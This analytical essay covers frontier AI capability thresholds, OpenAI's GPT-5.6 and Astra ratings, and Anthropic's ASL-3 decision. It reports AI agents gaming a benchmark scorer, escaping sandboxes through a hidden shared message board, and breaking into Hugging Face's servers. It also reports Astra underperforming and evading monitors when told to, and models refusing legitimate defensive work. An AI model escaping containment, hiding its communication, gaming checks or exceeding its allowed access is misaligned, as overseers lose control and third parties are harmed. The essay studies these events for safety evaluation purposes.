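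Evaluators who want an upper bound supplement their test scores with other evidence. METR judged that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk in the six months after its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It relied partly on the model's written reasoning and on OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation, and it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend. A company's assurances are harder for outsiders to check than test scores.

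Bowen and colleagues answer Barnett and Thiergart by treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. The measured gaps suggest the margin should be large. A twentyfold increase in token budget multiplied the length of the AISI cyber tasks that models could complete by about seven, and a change of scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.7's score by 14 to 28 points. A failed test is fairly convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model falls short by more than these amounts after training on the task, with refusals removed, and a larger budget no longer helps. If the model narrowly fails while its success rate is still rising at the token cap, evaluators should raise the cap before drawing a conclusion.

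## GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face break-in

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had High but not Critical ability in cybersecurity. It ruled out Critical ability because Sol had failed a test chosen to detect it. On 11 July, agents running on Sol and on an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Whether the break-in contradicts the finding depends on what the test measured and how much of the break-in Sol carried out.

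### The test behind the rule-out

OpenAI ran one test aimed specifically at the Critical level, called VulnLMP, which its system card describes in some detail. The model receives the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, and looks for exploitable flaws. Supporting software lets it follow many lines of investigation at once, for days if necessary. The model has to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard false leads and try to turn a bug into a working attack.

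OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead, because many bugs make a program stop without giving an attacker any control over it. To count as more than a lead, a result must be reproducible, and a checking system outside the model's control must confirm that the flaw affects security.

Sol kept investigations going for several days, reproduced crashes and analysed their causes. In its best runs, it found credible memory-handling flaws in hardened programs, and some of these gave it partial control, such as reading or altering data it should not have been able to reach. GPT-5.5 could use one flaw only to crash the program, but Sol gained partial control through it. Sol never combined these results into a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this to Sol's judgement, saying that it searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved long work and at turning a crash into control.

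This failure is more informative than most because OpenAI used real targets and a great deal of computing time. It also supervised and redirected the investigations. If that helped Sol, the failure is even stronger evidence that Sol is below the Critical threshold, which requires success without human intervention. But OpenAI did not publish the number of software projects or runs, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on Sol's success rate. OpenAI also limited its conclusion to software "in standard configurations". It extended the conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on easier tests.

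VulnLMP covers only part of the Critical definition. It tests whether a model can build exploits for unknown flaws, but a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI relied more on outside testers to assess that ability. AISI ran Sol on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never finished the attack on a second network with stronger defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. AISI judged that Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it already had a foothold and somebody directed it to attack.

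Irregular tested Sol on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 such challenges. One flaw Sol found let a user with read-only access take over a widely used database server. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit that flaw. Another flaw affected fully updated phones from a major manufacturer.

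Irregular still rated Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5, which had found the most severe of the same flaws. Irregular saw clear limits when Sol faced hardened targets or had to organise a long operation or hide its work. Sol solved none of the nine challenges in the hardest group. This is weak evidence, because by the formula for a string of failures, nine failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28% on such challenges.

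OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which the model receives a known flaw and has to build a working exploit for it. OpenAI reported the results for information only, with no capability threshold attached. The agents got out during runs of ExploitGym.

### From the first signal to the break-in

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and cuts off their internet access for many tasks. In the spring of 2026, the agents could still install software through an internal package service, which had its own connection to the outside. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used this service to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes.

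This began in training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found several cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

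On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to make themselves administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

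The agents' traffic then grew until the service failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the product's maker on 6 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

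All three signals came before the system card. When OpenAI published the card, its security staff had known for several days about a zero-day in a commercial product and an administrator-level compromise during a cyber test. OpenAI did not mention either in the card's cybersecurity chapter, or say in its later reports whether the people who classified GPT-5.6 had heard of them.

It isn't obvious that this knowledge should have changed Sol's rating. OpenAI's account of the June compromise names the research model but does not mention Sol. Irregular had already shown that Sol could find unknown flaws in real products, which OpenAI had counted as consistent with High. The signals gave a much clearer warning about containment. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response".

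By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. On 9 July, the day OpenAI published the card, they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July one agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used the exposed credentials and an unknown flaw to extract some of Hugging Face's own credentials from its data-processing servers. Later that day, a second flaw let them run commands on a server. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.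 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend.

Hugging Face detected the activity, shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also entered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets there. The next day OpenAI matched credentials from its investigation with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible.

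### How much the investigators could see

The best figures on the scale of the agents' activity come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

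The agents were trying to get credit for ExploitGym tasks, many of which were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

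*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticised the conditions of the investigation. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They could examine only the period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signal and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also had no access to the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away.

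METR also reports that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made their work look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. The counts of agents are more reliable than the descriptions of what they did. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. The results suggested that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it, because many had gaps.

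### Whose ability the break-in shows

METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol, which would be around 35 of the 700. The technical report lists what OpenAI could confirm about Sol's part in the attack on Hugging Face. One Sol agent checked that exposed user credentials worked and created a repository on the platform. A second repeated an attack that other agents had worked out, ran code on a different production server and obtained temporary credentials, but could not get much further with them. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A fourth took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of another dataset.

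No item on this list is the discovery of a new flaw. The Sol agents could follow a recipe against a live, defended system, which is useful to an attacker but far below Critical. The break-in is therefore compatible with ruling out Critical capability for Sol. In VulnLMP, a model could find pieces of an attack but not complete one, whereas the Sol agents completed their attack using pieces that others supplied.

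Their failure to discover anything is also weak evidence, because an agent that arrives at a board full of working attacks has little reason to invent another. Irregular's tests are a better guide to what Sol can discover, because it worked without such help. It found several zero-days in those tests.

The evidence against the research model is much stronger. It was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on it found exposed credentials, discovered unknown flaws and combined them, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to one instance of the model. OpenAI has said several times that it never intended to release this model. That affects the danger to the public but not the classification, because OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards for a Critical model during development.

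A third possibility is that the agents had the ability only as a group. OpenAI wrote that by pooling work across separate runs, the agents achieved much more than any one of them might have alone. METR reached a similar conclusion about the agents' attempts to cheat the benchmark. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks in order to get information for the others, which a lone agent could not have done.

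A simple model shows why sharing helps so much. Suppose an attack needs *s* separate discoveries and each agent has a probability *q* of making any one of them. If *k* agents work alone, at least one of them has to make every discovery itself, so the probability of success is

1 − (1 − *q*ˢ)ᵏ

If they share everything, each discovery only has to be made once by somebody, and the probability is

(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ)ˢ

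If a task requires four discoveries and each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of making each one, the first formula gives about a 0.06% chance of success and the second about 98%. A model could therefore score near zero when its copies are tested separately, even if they would nearly always succeed together.

The real agents were less evenly matched than this. In METR's timeline, one agent found the exposed credentials on 10 July and the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers the next morning. A different agent was the first to run commands on those servers. The agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. Sharing probably mattered most after each breakthrough, when hundreds of agents could build on it at once.

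A group's success should arguably count towards a model's rating. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do when equipped with tools, and anyone with enough money can run many copies of a model and give them a place to leave notes. VulnLMP already lets one model pursue many lines of work in parallel, so OpenAI seems to accept the principle. On that view, the group's success counts fully against the research model, which supplied 95% of the attackers. It counts much less against Sol, because nobody has shown what a few hundred Sol agents would do with a shared board and no stronger model posting on it. OpenAI could test this in a sealed environment.

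The agents began with credentials that were already exposed, which makes the break-in look less impressive, since finding them took persistence more than skill. But human attackers also start with leaked credentials when they can, and these gave access only to users' accounts. The agents still had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get from there into the company's own servers.

The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring about the version of Sol that customers use, but the finding concerns propensity, so it has no bearing on the capability rating.

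### The dispute over "Critical"

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted three policy specialists on whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical criteria, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. The model had worked on its own over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

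Calvin's claim is about the internal model, and the details that came out in August support that focus. Some critics at the time treated the two models as one, which was reasonable because OpenAI had described the attack as the work of "a combination" of them.

Johnson also pointed out OpenAI's best defence based on the wording of the definition. The definition calls for zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody knew whether the flaws in this attack covered the whole range. He suggested that a model might also have to break into the kernel, the core of an operating system, to qualify. The agents did exploit a kernel flaw on one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July, but it was already public and so not a zero-day. On a strict reading, the first half of the definition was therefore probably not met. The agents had found unknown flaws in a package service and in one company's platform,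 which would be hard to describe as "many" critical systems.

But the phrase about severity appears only in the first half, and a model needs to satisfy only one half. The second half covers novel attacks from a high-level goal and has no requirement about severity or number. OpenAI's description of the event is close to the wording of that second half. The company wrote that the agents identified novel vulnerabilities, successfully attacked "hardened production environments" and showed that sophisticated operations no longer need continuous human direction. As for the goal, nobody had suggested Hugging Face as a target, and the ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw.

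OpenAI could still reply that the agents achieved this together, while the definition refers to a model, although the argument about running many copies weakens that reply. It could also reply that Hugging Face was less hardened than the definition intends, given the exposed credentials and the flaws in its data-processing servers. This second reply is harder to assess, because any target looks less hardened after somebody has broken into it. Even allowing for both replies, the case that the research model meets the second half of the definition is stronger than the case that Sol meets either half.

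OpenAI gave neither reply. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical standard, but sent a statement in which it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that it would take the matter to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework after completing its review.

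OpenAI did not rate the research model in either of the documents it published on 26 August. It later announced that Astra would be the first model it designated as Critical, which implied that the research model had never received that label. By then OpenAI had already treated the research model much as the label would have required, stopping all training and use of it and its derivatives on 25 July. A rating would still have helped outsiders understand how OpenAI interprets its own definition. Nolan also connects the episode to an earlier dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to require extra safeguards.

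### Whether the tests had already shown it

A day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. It cited five sets of tests, including ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and two of Irregular's suites, in which the best models had found flaws in real software or taken over realistic systems. Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability put GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos well above the previous trend. The article treated the models' decision to attack a real company as a separate matter, though AISI had recently reported a model that responded to an impossible task by trying to get into the testing infrastructure.

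If Epoch AI is right, the tests worked. OpenAI had most of these results and published many of them in the system card. If OpenAI made a mistake, it did so when it turned the results into a rating, or earlier, when it set the Critical threshold above what the tests had shown, and more testing would not fix either mistake.

The argument is strong but limited. Epoch AI was predicting this kind of attack, while OpenAI was deciding whether Sol met a particular definition. Both could be right if the definition requires more than the attack did. Epoch AI also wrote before outsiders knew how small a part Sol had played. The tests it cited had measured Sol and other known models, but a research model that no outside group had tested made the main discoveries. The research model's success confirms a forecast about Sol only if the two have similar abilities. They are similar in size, which is some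 reason to think they do, but OpenAI had trained the research model differently.

The scale of the cooperation was also new. Jackson and Ford reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases of misaligned behaviour. None of the tests Epoch AI listed was designed to show what hundreds of agents would do if they found one another.

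Irregular drew a more cautious conclusion from some of the same results, judging that Sol was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's view than it first appears to. Sol solved slightly under 10% of Irregular's real-system challenges, so it would probably fail against any single target. But an attacker who tried 20 targets of similar difficulty would have about an 87% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes were independent.

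VulnLMP tested whether Sol could defeat particular well-defended programs chosen by the testers, whereas the agents in July chose their own targets. They tried whatever they could reach and concentrated on the weak points they found: an application on Modal that needed no password, then the exposed credentials, then the servers behind them. A model can fail VulnLMP and still do a great deal of damage when it is free to look for an easier way in. OpenAI had not tested this ability, so the rule-out provided little evidence about it.

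OpenAI misjudged the research model before any rating of it was published. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI was still measuring the model's cyber ability when the break-in happened, so it had chosen the test's precautions based on what it expected the test to show. Epoch AI's argument applies most strongly here. Sol's results were available before the break-in, and they gave OpenAI good reason to expect a model of the same size with more training in persistence to be highly capable. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

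## Claude Opus 4 and Astra: acting when a threshold could not be ruled out

If a developer waits for proof that a model is dangerous, a misjudgement like OpenAI's leaves the model under weak safeguards until something goes wrong. A precautionary classification avoids this by applying stronger safeguards while it is still unclear whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as did OpenAI with Astra in August 2026. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards beforehand and released its model with them, whereas OpenAI had to stop part of its work while it built them.

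### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links its capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. All of Anthropic's earlier models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding its parameters against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The threshold at issue for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

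According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also requires the company to apply the higher standard if it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. A model that falls just short of the threshold in tests therefore still needs the safeguards.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the model had not technically passed the threshold, but that Anthropic could not rule out that it had. Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 proactive and said that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But Anthropic had little choice under a literal reading of the policy, because it had not shown that Opus 4 was well below the threshold.

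Anthropic justified the decision largely by the progress it expected rather than by any particular test score. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but expected that near-future models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that the company began preparing the safeguards for those models in advance. Using the safeguards on Opus 4 let staff test and refine them before a model definitely required them.

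The safeguards against misuse were narrow. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise particular content, checked conversations in real time and blocked material that could help with weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards consistently enough for someone to extract a long series of instructions. Anthropic did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up. It reported that the classifiers required only moderate extra computation. To protect the model's parameters, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The parameters are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, and Anthropic could notice the unusual traffic.

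Anthropic could also reverse the decision. It kept testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed anything stronger than ASL-3, and that conclusion had all the weaknesses of treating failed tests as evidence that a model lacks a capability.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. It published its main results on 1 September, when it announced that Astra had met the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of this evidence OpenAI had on 6 August.

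One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported that Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens.

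During this second test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. This was incidental evidence from a structured evaluation, since the benchmark scored the exploitation of known flaws. The Critical definition concerns unknown flaws, so the attack was more relevant to it than the benchmark score was.

The expert assessments were more directly relevant to the definition. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a complete attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI had ruled out Critical ability in Sol mainly because Sol never completed such an attack in VulnLMP.

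These results also give outsiders some idea of how OpenAI interprets its own definition. Its summary of the finding follows the first half of the definition, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but the complete attacks it described were on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may interpret "many" loosely. If a few well-chosen targets are enough, there is also a stronger case for rating July's research model as Critical, although a modern browser is probably harder to attack than the systems those agents attacked.

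OpenAI announced no pass mark for ExploitBench, and benchmark scores alone would have been confusing. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which, like ExploitBench, tests the exploitation of known flaws. A developer could have set pass marks that Astra met on one benchmark and missed on the other.

### What OpenAI paused

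OpenAI paused different kinds of work at different times. The table combines the accounts in *Path to Astra*, the 7 August announcement and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI paused | Purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | To secure the research systems |
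| For two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| From 7 August | Work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra might be Critical |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To set higher standards for the training environment |

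Other research, product work and some smaller training runs continued. On 18 August many Astra projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber ability.

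### The new monitoring and its cost

OpenAI also changed its monitoring so that small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

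If everything goes to plan, the pause comes about an hour after the first sign. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a pause after an hour would have come soon enough to interrupt it. OpenAI required the monitoring for every model at least as capable as Sol during reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. From 7 August, it extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra.

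OpenAI estimated that monitoring required extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it. Constantin described the extra compute as a fifth of the machine, which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything. If monitored inference took up half of a company's computing capacity, the extra compute would equal 10% of that capacity.

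### Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it could not rule out Critical ability. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

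The safeguards had to cover people who misuse the model and harmful actions the model takes by itself. To test for misuse, OpenAI gave models prompts designed to trick them into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. An 8.5% failure rate would be high if refusals were the only barrier, because an attacker can keep trying, but OpenAI also used classifiers and checked activity across conversations.

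OpenAI drew on the unplanned July break-in to design a test of Astra's own conduct. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the model opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

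OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The finding still weakens the case for release, because OpenAI relied on monitoring written reasoning as one of its safeguards, and this had become less dependable for Astra, the model that most needed it.

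### How much the Hugging Face incident mattered

OpenAI described the incident's role in several ways. It said that Astra took no part in the break-in. On 18 August it said that the incident and the Astra finding were two separate developments that together made stronger safeguards urgent. Forlini reported that OpenAI also told reporters that day that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* paraphrased this more weakly, as a denial that the measures were "simply a reaction". On 1 September a spokesperson told reporters that Astra's release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then spent extra time on safety.

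Treating the rating and the response separately makes these statements easier to reconcile. The rating seems to rest on Astra's own results. A complete attack on a hardened browser would be strong evidence of Critical ability even if no OpenAI model had escaped, and OpenAI never cited the break-in as evidence of what Astra could do. The incident may have made leaders more willing to act on uncertain results. They announced the Astra finding 17 days after admitting responsibility for the break-in, while critics were asking why no model had been rated Critical. OpenAI has published nothing that settles whether this affected the decision.

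The Hugging Face incident clearly prompted more of OpenAI's response than the finding that Astra might be Critical. According to the system card, OpenAI first introduced strict controls for training and evaluation because of the incident, then strengthened them after the Astra finding. If the two-week training pause began soon after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July, it was over, or nearly over, before that finding. In that case, the finding explains the extra restrictions on Astra, including monitoring whenever it used tools.

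Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have classified Astra as it did, but contained it less securely. OpenAI had left the research model unmonitored because it underestimated the model, and might have repeated the mistake with Astra. The incident provided little evidence about Astra's ability, but a great deal about whether OpenAI could contain such a capable model.

### The case for putting the burden on the developer

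Other industries already expect whoever creates a risk to justify it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

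There is also an argument from expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the threshold, *C* the cost of the extra safeguards, *H* the expected harm from releasing such a model without them, and *e* the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent. The safeguards are worth their cost if

*p* > *C* / (*e* · *H*)

Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm *H* is then $2 billion. If the safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm and cost $80 million, a developer should use them whenever *p*, the probability that the model is above the threshold, exceeds 5%, so waiting for near certainty would be a serious mistake.

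The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for a capability. If safeguards are needed only after a test detects it, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. Requiring the developer to show that the capability is absent gives it a reason to improve its tests, because poor ones would leave the safeguards in place. Astra also shows that precaution can be right, since within 25 days the assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to a finding that the model met the threshold.

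### The case against

Under the same formula, the safeguards in the example would be worthwhile at a cost of $800 million only if the model was more likely than not to be above the threshold. Halting a large training run can be much more expensive than adding a classifier, so the evidence that justified ASL-3 for Opus 4 might not justify a long pause.

Precautions can hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Forlini reported that this had already happened to Hugging Face with Anthropic's models, which refused when the company tried to use them against the July attack, so it turned to an open Chinese model instead. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind less careful rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later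 made this argument in support of shared limits.

A precautionary threshold can also trigger too easily. No number of failed tests proves that a model lacks a capability, so under a strict enough standard a developer could never rule one out. As tests become saturated, every new model may fall into the same category. OpenAI's precautionary High rating in biology already covers all three GPT-5.6 models, from the largest to the smallest, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A developer can limit this problem by stating in advance how probable a capability must be before the safeguards apply.

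If thresholds trigger often and responding to them is expensive, companies have a motive to rewrite them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accuses Anthropic of doing so with Opus 4. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it then treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked.

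The criticism is fair as a complaint about a dropped promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't rule out the next level. The policy described the more dangerous capability, CBRN-4, and Anthropic could test for it without specifying the safeguards it would require. The missing definition would have mattered a great deal if Opus 4 had come close to CBRN-4, because Anthropic would have had no published standard to apply.

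On balance, the case for precaution is strong when the safeguards already exist and the developer can remove them later, as with Opus 4. It is weaker when the only response is to stop work. Astra's own test results were strong enough to justify a pause anyway, and OpenAI could have shortened the pause by preparing sooner.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August, 11 days after it first invoked the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Critics of precaution would predict this timing, but so would anyone who thought a framework written mostly in 2023 was outdated. OpenAI said the new version would bring together safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. Constantin reported that outside organisations would take part.

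Responsibility for the framework was also disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate areas. This puts the assessors closer to the engineers, but it may make it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for a rating.

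The first substantial part of the new approach appeared on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

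卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documents cover the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff learn of something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

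This goes further than a precautionary rating, because the developer has to justify a training run before anyone has tested the finished model. A single unconvinced reviewer can veto the run. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for the research they would be stopping. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it.

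OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes safety cases and sets out how safeguards change as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and classifiers.

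These documents deal with procedure. Whether the rewrite makes the thresholds themselves stricter or looser will depend on how OpenAI redefines High and Critical.

A real failure had tested the new procedure on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a network configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central control system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the delay after an order, but most of the delay in September occurred while people were deciding what to do.

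## Runs in which the model cheated: how scoring rules hide or inflate capability

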